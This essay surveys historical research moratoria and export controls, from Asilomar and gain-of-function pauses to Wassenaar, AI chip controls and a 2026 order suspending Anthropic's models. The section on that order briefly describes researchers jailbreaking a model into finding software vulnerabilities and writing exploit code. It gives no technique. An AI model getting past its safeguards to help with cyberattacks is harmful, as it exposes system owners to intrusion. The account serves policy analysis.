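Even weak encryption would have made the NSA's surveillance harder if enough people had used it. Interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. *It Came From Planet Clipper* explains that encryption marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but once many do, the important messages are hidden among the rest. The agency therefore had a reason to discourage encryption even among people it had no interest in spying on.

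The National Research Council accepted that the controls had a real effect abroad, because over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. But it noted that Americans rarely used encryption either, though no law restricted their use of it.

Outsiders cannot assess the value of the intelligence that the delay produced, because it is secret. Thirteen of the sixteen members of the National Research Council's panel had security clearances, and many were former officials. The panel still concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and it recommended relaxing the controls rather than abolishing them. Its conclusion applied to 1996 and the years to come. In the 1970s and 1980s, few civilians wanted encryption, so the controls did little harm and the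 NSA's case for them was much stronger.

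## Pauses and bans in the life sciences

Biologists called the first famous pause in their field themselves, whereas in cryptography officials tried to slow down researchers who mostly wanted to carry on. In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with DNA. Time's *Doomsday* compared this with the physicists' attempt to withhold their fission results in 1939. The biologists went further, because the physicists had kept quiet about their experiments but continued to do them. MIRI's draft cites the conference that followed the biologists' request as a precedent.

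### The 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that tumour genes might end up in *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and persuaded Berg to hold off. But in 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco put new genes into *E. coli* and showed that the bacteria copied them, and other laboratories could soon do the same.

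*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, asked only for caution with other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern was about potential risks and that they had few data.

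The request was narrow enough that a biologist could usually tell whether it covered her next experiment. It also had a natural end point in the meeting planned for early the following year.

### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Sixty came from outside the United States, and sixteen were reporters who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Lawyers warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, less sympathetic outsiders would step in, according to Michigan Public (2025).

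The Asilomar conference agreed that most research on recombinant DNA should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and listed a few experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
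| Low | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria | DNA from mammals and birds |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste | Adding drug resistance to the more dangerous human germs |
| Deferred | None judged good enough | Toxin genes, DNA from highly dangerous germs |

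One safeguard was to use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety did not depend only on physical barriers and careful lab work. The 1976 NIH guidelines turned this into a measurable standard. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

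The dangers turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. Biologists found that species exchange genes in nature anyway, and the weakened bacteria worked as intended. The NIH began to loosen the rules in 1979, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to committees at each institution. Looking back after twenty years, Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

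In his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the recombinant DNA controversy set research back by two or three years at most. Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, blames part of the delay on the 1976 guidelines. They had no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to relax a rule could look like attempts to break it. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions made it harder to do the experiments that would have shown how large the risks were. Any restriction on a poorly understood technology may have this effect.

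Some laboratories also lost time for reasons that had little to do with safety. In 1978 a Harvard group took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a British germ-defence laboratory because the work required P4 containment. Genentech, a new company, built the gene chemically, which the rules restricted much less, and succeeded first.

### Why biologists complied

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a presidential bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the voluntary pause. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a violation could have escaped notice, but biologists had strong reasons to comply. Few laboratories could do the work, and their members knew one another. The federal government funded most of the research and could withdraw the money. Scientists also needed to publish to get credit, and the 1976 guidelines asked them to describe their containment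 measures in their papers.

Scientists working with recombinant DNA also feared stricter rules than the NIH's. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, and the city of Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped some of it for several months. None of the bills passed, partly because the NIH's system seemed to be working.

The few violations came to light through journalists and gossip. Early in 1977 two researchers at UCSF used a carrier for foreign genes that the NIH's committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. One of them had misunderstood a message passed on by telephone. He destroyed the bacteria containing the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned, and started again. A reporter at *Science* exposed the breach that September, but investigations led to no penalty. The NIH also held up a Harvard biologist's recombinant DNA grants for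 five months over a missing document, then found that he had followed the safety rules.

Martin Cline's case was far more serious. In July 1980 Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told both that he would not use recombinant DNA. The day after he finished, his university's ethics committee rejected the plan. Rumours reached the NIH, and Cline denied the experiments before the *Los Angeles Times* reported them. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to his applications. Cook-Deegan thinks the punishment was fair because it mainly damaged Cline's reputation, which Cline had probably hoped to enhance.

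### Who was outside the rules

The NIH's rules did not bind privately funded companies, but Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly still submitted proposals to the agency's committee for review. Commercial interests had been present from the beginning. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method before Asilomar, and one of the conference's organisers knew but told nobody, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The patent eventually brought in about $255 million. The universities therefore had a good financial reason to want the pause to end, though that doesn't mean the safety concerns were insincere.

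The Soviet Union was a much larger gap. Its delegation, which had five members according to Vermeer and three according to the South Seattle Emerald, joined the consensus. The Emerald, summarising an essay by the biologist Matthew Cobb, reports that the Soviet scientists hid their links to germ weapons work, which Biopreparat was by then pursuing. The organisers had kept biological warfare off the agenda on the grounds that the Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with it. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, argues that they had to exclude military and industrial uses because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls by the NIH. In any case, the conference dealt with laboratory accidents and had no way to restrain a government that wanted dangerous germs.

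### The bird flu experiments

Biologists tried a voluntary pause again in 2012, over research on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely spreads between people, but it had killed about 60 per cent of the nearly 600 people then known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier altered the virus, then passed it repeatedly from one ferret to another. Kawaoka put an H5 gene into a human flu virus. The NIH funded both men, who said they wanted to know which changes in wild viruses to watch for.

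In December 2011 an American government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not compel anyone, but the journals held the papers back. Officials then looked for a way to send the missing details only to people who needed them, but export and freedom of information laws made this difficult. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's.

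The Dutch government had more power. It told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, because European rules covered technology that could be used for weapons. Fouchier first said he would publish without one, though he could have faced prison. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence within days. Both papers had appeared in full by June 2012. Fouchier's employer still sued over the licence requirement and lost in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds.

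In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. They extended it to a year to give governments time to write rules. The most disputed experiments were already finished, so the halt postponed follow-up work rather than the discovery. As at Asilomar, nobody is known to have broken the halt, and nearly everyone with the skills to do so had signed the announcement.

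### The American funding pauses

The American government imposed the next pause itself. "Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the disputed work could make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

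The NIH identified 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. Some exemptions were easy to justify. For instance, ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists needed an adapted virus to test vaccines on them. The official label clearly covered much research that officials did not want to stop.

The pause ended in December 2017, when a federal committee began to review such projects before the government funded them. The committee met in private and depended on funding agencies to refer projects to it. By 2021 it had reviewed only three. Supporters could say that little research was dangerous enough to need review, but outsiders had no good way to check that claim.

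A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that funded bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, showed how much depended on those referrals. During the pause, the NIH decided that the grant's experiments with hybrid viruses were not covered, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one hybrid became sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. The viruses in the reported experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. In January 2025, long after the experiments, the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

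President Trump ordered a new pause on 5 May 2025, the day before a stricter review policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect. His executive order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a replacement policy, and ended support for such work in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also told officials to plan oversight of research done without federal money, which the earlier pause had not covered.

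By July the NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might be covered, including some on tuberculosis, and asked scientists to suspend work. The order defines the research it covers by what an experiment could reasonably be expected to do to a germ, so it can cover much more than the three groups of viruses in the 2014 pause. Officials missed the early September 2025 deadline for publishing the new policy, so researchers had to work under a pause whose limits the government had not settled.

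### He Jiankui

Scientists who break funding rules usually lose money, but He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went to prison for editing human embryos. In 2018 he altered the embryos with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing DNA, and twin girls were born from them that autumn. The girls can pass the changes on to their own children. He wanted to disable *CCR5*, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells, because the fathers he recruited had the virus. Clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the girls gained little from the edits and risked unintended changes to their DNA.

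In November 2018 a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, not an inspector, discovered He Jiankui's entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials and published the story, and He announced the births in online videos. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy. Vermeer counts their failure to stop him as part of a wider failure of governance.

Chinese rules from 2003 forbade implanting edited embryos but set no clear criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. The court found that he had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues. A third edited child had been born by then. In 2021, China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison.

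In 2019 a group that included some of CRISPR's inventors called for countries to stop all clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period. Vermeer notes that other leading scientists thought a moratorium would be unhelpful, and that scientific academies and the World Health Organization instead proposed conditions for future use in their reports.

National laws on heritable genome editing differ. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions. None expressly permitted it. Germany criminalizes it, while the United States relies on a clause in annual spending bills that stops the drug regulator from considering applications. A clinic could look for a country with no rule. In 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, though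 it said it would not go ahead until it had shown the method to be safe.

Broad bans can also stop treatments that lawmakers never considered. Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, small structures in the cell that have their own DNA. Doctors can prevent a child from inheriting these faults by moving the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg. Cook-Deegan warned in 1997 that German law probably made this a crime, although it was hard to see whom the ban protected. Britain legalised a form of the treatment in 2015, and doctors there reported eight births from it in 2025. The American spending clause still blocks the treatment.

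### Human cloning

No one is known to have cloned a person, nearly thirty years after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, and Britain's 2001 law set a maximum sentence of ten years. In the United States, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within days of the news about Dolly, but Congress never passed a general ban. A 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding.

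Enforcement doesn't explain this record well. No one is known to have been convicted of cloning a person, and cloners could have gone to places without a law against it. Cook-Deegan wrote that it was hard to think of an urgent medical reason to clone anyone, and infertile couples can usually use donated eggs or sperm. There may still be some demand, since people pay around $50,000 to clone a dog.

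Cloning's high failure rate probably matters at least as much. When Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys from fetal cells in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. At that rate, each human birth would take about 40 embryos and ten women, with many miscarriages. He Jiankui needed only ordinary fertility treatment and a cheap gene-editing tool. Human cloning and the editing of embryos were both widely condemned, but he broke the rule that was easier to break, so the cloning ban has never been seriously tested.

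### Were the pauses too cheap to matter?

Scientists may have accepted these pauses because they gave up little. The voluntary DNA pause lasted about seven months, the flu researchers stopped for a year, and nearly half the projects in the 2014 funding pause got exemptions. These cases don't show that researchers would accept a decades-long ban on their main line of work, which MIRI's draft would require.

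Defenders reply that the pauses changed what scientists regard as normal. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees Asilomar's legacy in its approach to self-regulation rather than in its particular rules. Some of the oversight has also lasted. American institutions that receive NIH money for recombinant DNA work must still have a biosafety committee, long after the original fears faded. The reaction to He Jiankui was so hostile that even scientists who opposed a moratorium condemned what he had done.

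The reply is convincing for mainstream researchers, who need grants, journals and colleagues. It is much less convincing for a determined individual like Cline or He, and it fails for a secret state programme. Cook-Deegan thought the DNA rules were a success, but he also expected compliance to have limits. He compared the pause to racing drivers holding position for a few laps under a caution flag, and thought the drivers would react very differently to a permanent limit on their engines.

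Funders have also lost some of their control over research, because a condition on federal grants reaches a smaller share of the work when companies pay for more of it. In 1986 the American government spent $6.8 billion on health research and industry spent $6.2 billion. By 1995, according to Walters's foreword, industry was spending $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion.

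## Export controls on technology, and the exemption for basic research

Export controls let a government require its companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, designs or software abroad, even if they take no public money. During the Cold War, Western governments used such licences to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union, and had to decide how much of science to count as technology.

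### CoCom and the Toshiba case

The United States and its main European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in November 1949. It met privately in Paris and was not based on a treaty. It eventually had seventeen members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept three lists of items to withhold from Communist countries. One covered weapons, another covered nuclear equipment, and the third, which caused most of the arguments, covered civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools.

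CoCom's members had to agree unanimously to change a list or allow an exception. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, the French government had to bring the sale to the committee, where any other member could block it. This gave the United States a veto over its allies' trade, but only while they chose to cooperate. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter embargo that members applied to China, and most of the others soon followed. CoCom had no inspectors, and each government policed its own companies.

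In the worst known violation, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines for cutting ships' propellers. The sale took place in the early 1980s and was worth about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. They could shape propeller blades precisely enough to make submarines quieter and harder to track. The sellers got their export licences by describing the equipment as simpler models that the rules allowed.

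Governments learned of the sale from a former employee of the trading company that had arranged it, who wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. Japanese police made arrests only in 1987, after heavy American pressure. A court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended sentences. The time limit for prosecuting some of the offences had already run out.

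The United States punished the companies much more severely than their own courts did. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred the federal government from buying from either parent company. Japan raised its maximum prison sentence for such exports from three years to five. The sanctions worked because both companies needed American customers.

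It is less certain how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. American officials blamed them for quieter Soviet submarines, but the Soviet Union had been launching quieter designs since the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Americans spying for the Soviet Union had also told it how easily the US Navy could hear its older submarines.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994 because the Soviet bloc no longer existed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each decides what to license. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, but any of them may still make it. If the goods are among the more sensitive ones, the member that makes the sale has to tell the rest afterwards.

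Adding anything to the lists still takes consensus, so Russia can block controls aimed at itself. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies have coordinated some new controls outside the arrangement, such as those on quantum computers.

The Wassenaar lists cover technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, but exempt anything already public and "basic scientific research". The arrangement defines such research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. The exemption clearly covers a physicist studying how light behaves in a crystal, but not an engineer using the result to design a missile sensor. Much of modern machine learning would fit this definition poorly, because researchers usually test a new training method by whether it makes a useful system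 work better.

### The dispute over open science

The United States drew the line in a different place after a dispute in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration believed the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities and conferences as well as from companies. Officials asked some universities to limit what visiting Chinese and Soviet scholars could see. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to unclassified papers scheduled for an optics conference in San Diego, and their authors withdrew over 100 of them within days of the opening.

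The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, and the panel received secret intelligence briefings. Its September 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, concluded that the Soviet Union was gaining a great deal of American technology, but that very little of it came from universities and open scientific communication. Most of it came through spying, illegal sales and legal trade. The panel argued that the United States would stay ahead by doing research faster, which required openness, rather than by hiding results.

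The Corson panel wanted the government to classify the few university projects that really needed secrecy and leave nearly all the others alone. It accepted a small grey area between the two, where research had to meet all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing quickly, and little time passes between basic science and its application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and concerns production methods.
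- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other countries that have the information protect it equally well.

For government-funded work in this area, the panel suggested keeping nationals of certain countries off the project and giving officials sixty days to comment on papers. It did not think officials should be able to forbid publication unless they classified the work.

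President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, went further towards openness than the Corson panel had by dropping the panel's grey area. Under the directive, the government may restrict federally funded fundamental research only by classifying it, unless a statute provides otherwise. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and excludes companies' proprietary research, industrial design and production. This definition is wider than Wassenaar's because it includes applied research.

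NSDD-189 is still in force, and the Bush administration reaffirmed it two months after the attacks of September 2001. But it is a presidential policy, so any president could withdraw it. Its exception for statutes also leaves the "born secret" rule for nuclear data in place. The export regulations have their own exemption for research that researchers intend to publish, whoever funds it. Researchers can lose that exemption by agreeing to let a sponsor restrict publication, and it doesn't cover controlled equipment or secret designs that they use in their work.

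### Deemed exports and the conviction of J. Reece Roth

If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in the same office, American law treats this as an export to China. This "deemed export" may need a licence, just as sending the drawings to Beijing would. The rule covers foreign colleagues on work visas, but not permanent residents or people with refugee protection.

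J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for violating the similar rule in the arms-export regulations. He was working with a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas, instead of wing flaps. The contract made clear that export controls applied, but Roth gave two of his graduate students, Xin Dai from China and Sirous Nourgostar from Iran, access to technical data from the project.

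In 2006 the university's export control officer warned Roth that the project was restricted and that he should not take its data to China. He took project documents on a lecture tour there anyway, and had a paper containing some of the data emailed to him through a Chinese professor's account. Federal agents searched his belongings when he came back.

A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 on 18 counts of conspiracy, illegal arms exports and wire fraud. In July 2009 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. A physicist at the company pleaded guilty and got 14 months. Roth argued that the work was still basic research and that he had not known the data were on the munitions list. In January 2011 an appeal court upheld his conviction. It held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data were on the list. Prosecutors also did not have to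 show that anyone in China or Iran had used the data.

Roth had a contract and an explicit warning, so he is a poor example of a scientist caught unawares. But his students were in Tennessee legally and doing what their supervisor asked, and much of what they learned would have been lawful to share if the sponsor had been a company planning to publish. In a university laboratory, people in the same meetings can fall under different rules, and the professor is responsible for keeping them apart.

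### The rule on intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members tried to control spyware, which European companies had been selling to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data or make a program follow outside instructions. They put controls on the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and on the technology for developing it, but not on the intrusion software itself.

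The trouble came mainly from the control on technology. Security researchers look for flaws in software so that its makers can fix them. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, they often write an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to break in. An exploit easily fits the definition of intrusion software, so a researcher could need a licence to send an explanation of how to write one to a software company in another country.

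The usual exemptions were of little help. Public information is exempt, so a researcher could post the explanation online, where criminals could read it too. But a responsible researcher tells the manufacturer privately and publishes only when there is a repair. Until then the information isn't public, so the rule put the heavier burden on the safer way of sharing it.

When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the Wassenaar export rules in May 2015, it received over 260 comments, nearly all of them critical. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. That year, doubts about the export rules led Hewlett-Packard to pull out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo whose organisers passed the flaws that contestants found to manufacturers. A British student, Grant Willcox, left exploits out of his published dissertation, partly for the same reason. The Commerce Department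 dropped its draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the software control to command-and-control products, which operate intrusion software remotely, and exempted ordinary updates. The correction took four years, although working researchers could have quickly tested the original definition against their daily work. The licences also did not reliably stop the spyware trade. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed exports of the Pegasus spyware to several governments that used it against journalists.

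### American controls on AI chips

Controls on AI began with hardware. In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, which forced some engineers to choose between their jobs and their citizenship or green cards. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip slowed just enough to be legal, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The United States banned H800 sales to China in October 2023. It has since changed its policy more than once on the weaker chips that Nvidia may sell there.

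These rules do not restrict AI papers. American and Chinese laboratories publish training methods, and models that anyone may download are normally outside the export regulations too. But in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added a control on the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a copy of them is in effect a copy of the model. The Trump administration never enforced this control and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

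Smugglers have moved chips on a large scale, though nobody knows how large. The research group Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China despite the controls by the end of 2025 (The Blaze, *Nvidia scandal gets crazier*, 2026). The buyers include Chinese universities on the American blacklist, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

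In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. They said they had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations so far, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Commerce had begun looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a no-sell list in June 2025. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary nevertheless went on receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the government's permission. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole?*

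The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, is small for this job. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. BIS had also added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

Renting chips abroad had been a legal way round the controls, and BIS's November 2026 rule targeted these "remote computing arrangements". As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres have to check who owns their customers, and chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,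 Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally requires a licence unless the customer is American-owned.

BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 that is about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit equals roughly 760 chips. MIRI's draft would ban training at 10²⁴ operations, which a company renting that many chips could perform in about 15 days at full speed or a month at half speed. BIS is trying to keep the largest projects out of Chinese hands, so its rule can leave out many smaller projects that a ban on superintelligence would have to cover.

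Supporters of the chip controls point out that Chinese chips remain well behind American ones and that Chinese laboratories complain of shortages. Critics answer that those laboratories have learned to use chips more efficiently, and that the controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Both are probably right. The controls seem to have made training more expensive in China without preventing laboratories there from building strong models, a result closer to CoCom's than to that of a ban.

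### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the American government applied export law to finished AI models. On 9 June the American company Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

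On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to export either model to any country, or to release it to any foreign national, even one inside the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and that evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

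Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak. It also said that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

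Researchers at Amazon reported the jailbreak. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the company's own tests of its product, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same code. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, but S&P Global's report of the hearing gives no details of that evaluation. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

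On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. Access returned on 1 July. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

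The order's legality is doubtful. The deemed-export rule applies when someone releases technology or source code, but a person who types a question into Fable sees only the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best reply is that a rival could distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion, a legal software company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the order.

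### What the order did to foreign researchers

The order also made it unlawful for Anthropic's own foreign staff to use the model that their company had just built. They got Mythos 5 back two weeks later, on 26 June, when Commerce exempted them and the foreign employees of the approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The order had also shut out people defending computer networks in allied countries, whom Mythos 5 was partly meant to help.

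A longer ban of this kind would affect a large part of the field. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some are now citizens or permanent residents, to whom the rule would not apply. The article also reports that administration officials earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

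The exemption for fundamental research would not protect these employees, because the leading companies keep their models' weights and many of their methods secret. Ordinary licensing would be slow, because each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. The exceptions that let nationals of some allied countries see certain technology don't cover Chinese nationals.

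Just Security recommends the approach aircraft and chip companies already use, in which an employer decides who may see what and screens people according to the harm they could do. Most staff would need only a basic check, while the few who could copy a model's weights would face a thorough investigation. This is more sensible than a ban by nationality, since an American can also steal a model. Laboratories would still have to log employees' prompts to unreleased models and the models' outputs, and investigate some employees' foreign contacts.

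## Whether policing scientists chills lawful research: pathogen licensing and the China Initiative

A chilling effect is lawful activity that people give up because they fear investigation or punishment. Much of the evidence comes from individual stories, like that of the British student who left exploits out of his dissertation partly because of the rule on intrusion software. Such stories can't show how much research a whole field lost. Social scientists have tried to measure that loss in two American cases: the licensing of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against espionage that put many university scientists under suspicion.

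Rules can also reduce research without frightening anyone. *Opportunity cost case studies BSAT regulations and DURC policies* (Berger, 2018) separates the direct costs of complying with the pathogen rules, such as time and money, from indirect ones, such as abandoned research and lost training. A larger grant could solve the problem if a laboratory drops an experiment because it can't afford guards, but it won't help much if the director drops it because she fears prison for a mistake on a form.

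### How to measure research that nobody did

Researchers look for indirect traces of abandoned work.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations | Whether scientists published less, or others used their work less | Projects that nobody began, and effects that take years to reach print |
| Funding per paper | Whether research became more expensive | Whether the money went on security or on costlier experiments |
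| Joint papers | Whether scientists stopped working with people elsewhere | Other causes, such as visa rules and closed borders |
| Changes of address on papers | Whether scientists moved abroad | Better offers abroad, and students who never came |
| Surveys | What scientists fear, and why | Whether they act on it, and what people who didn't answer think |

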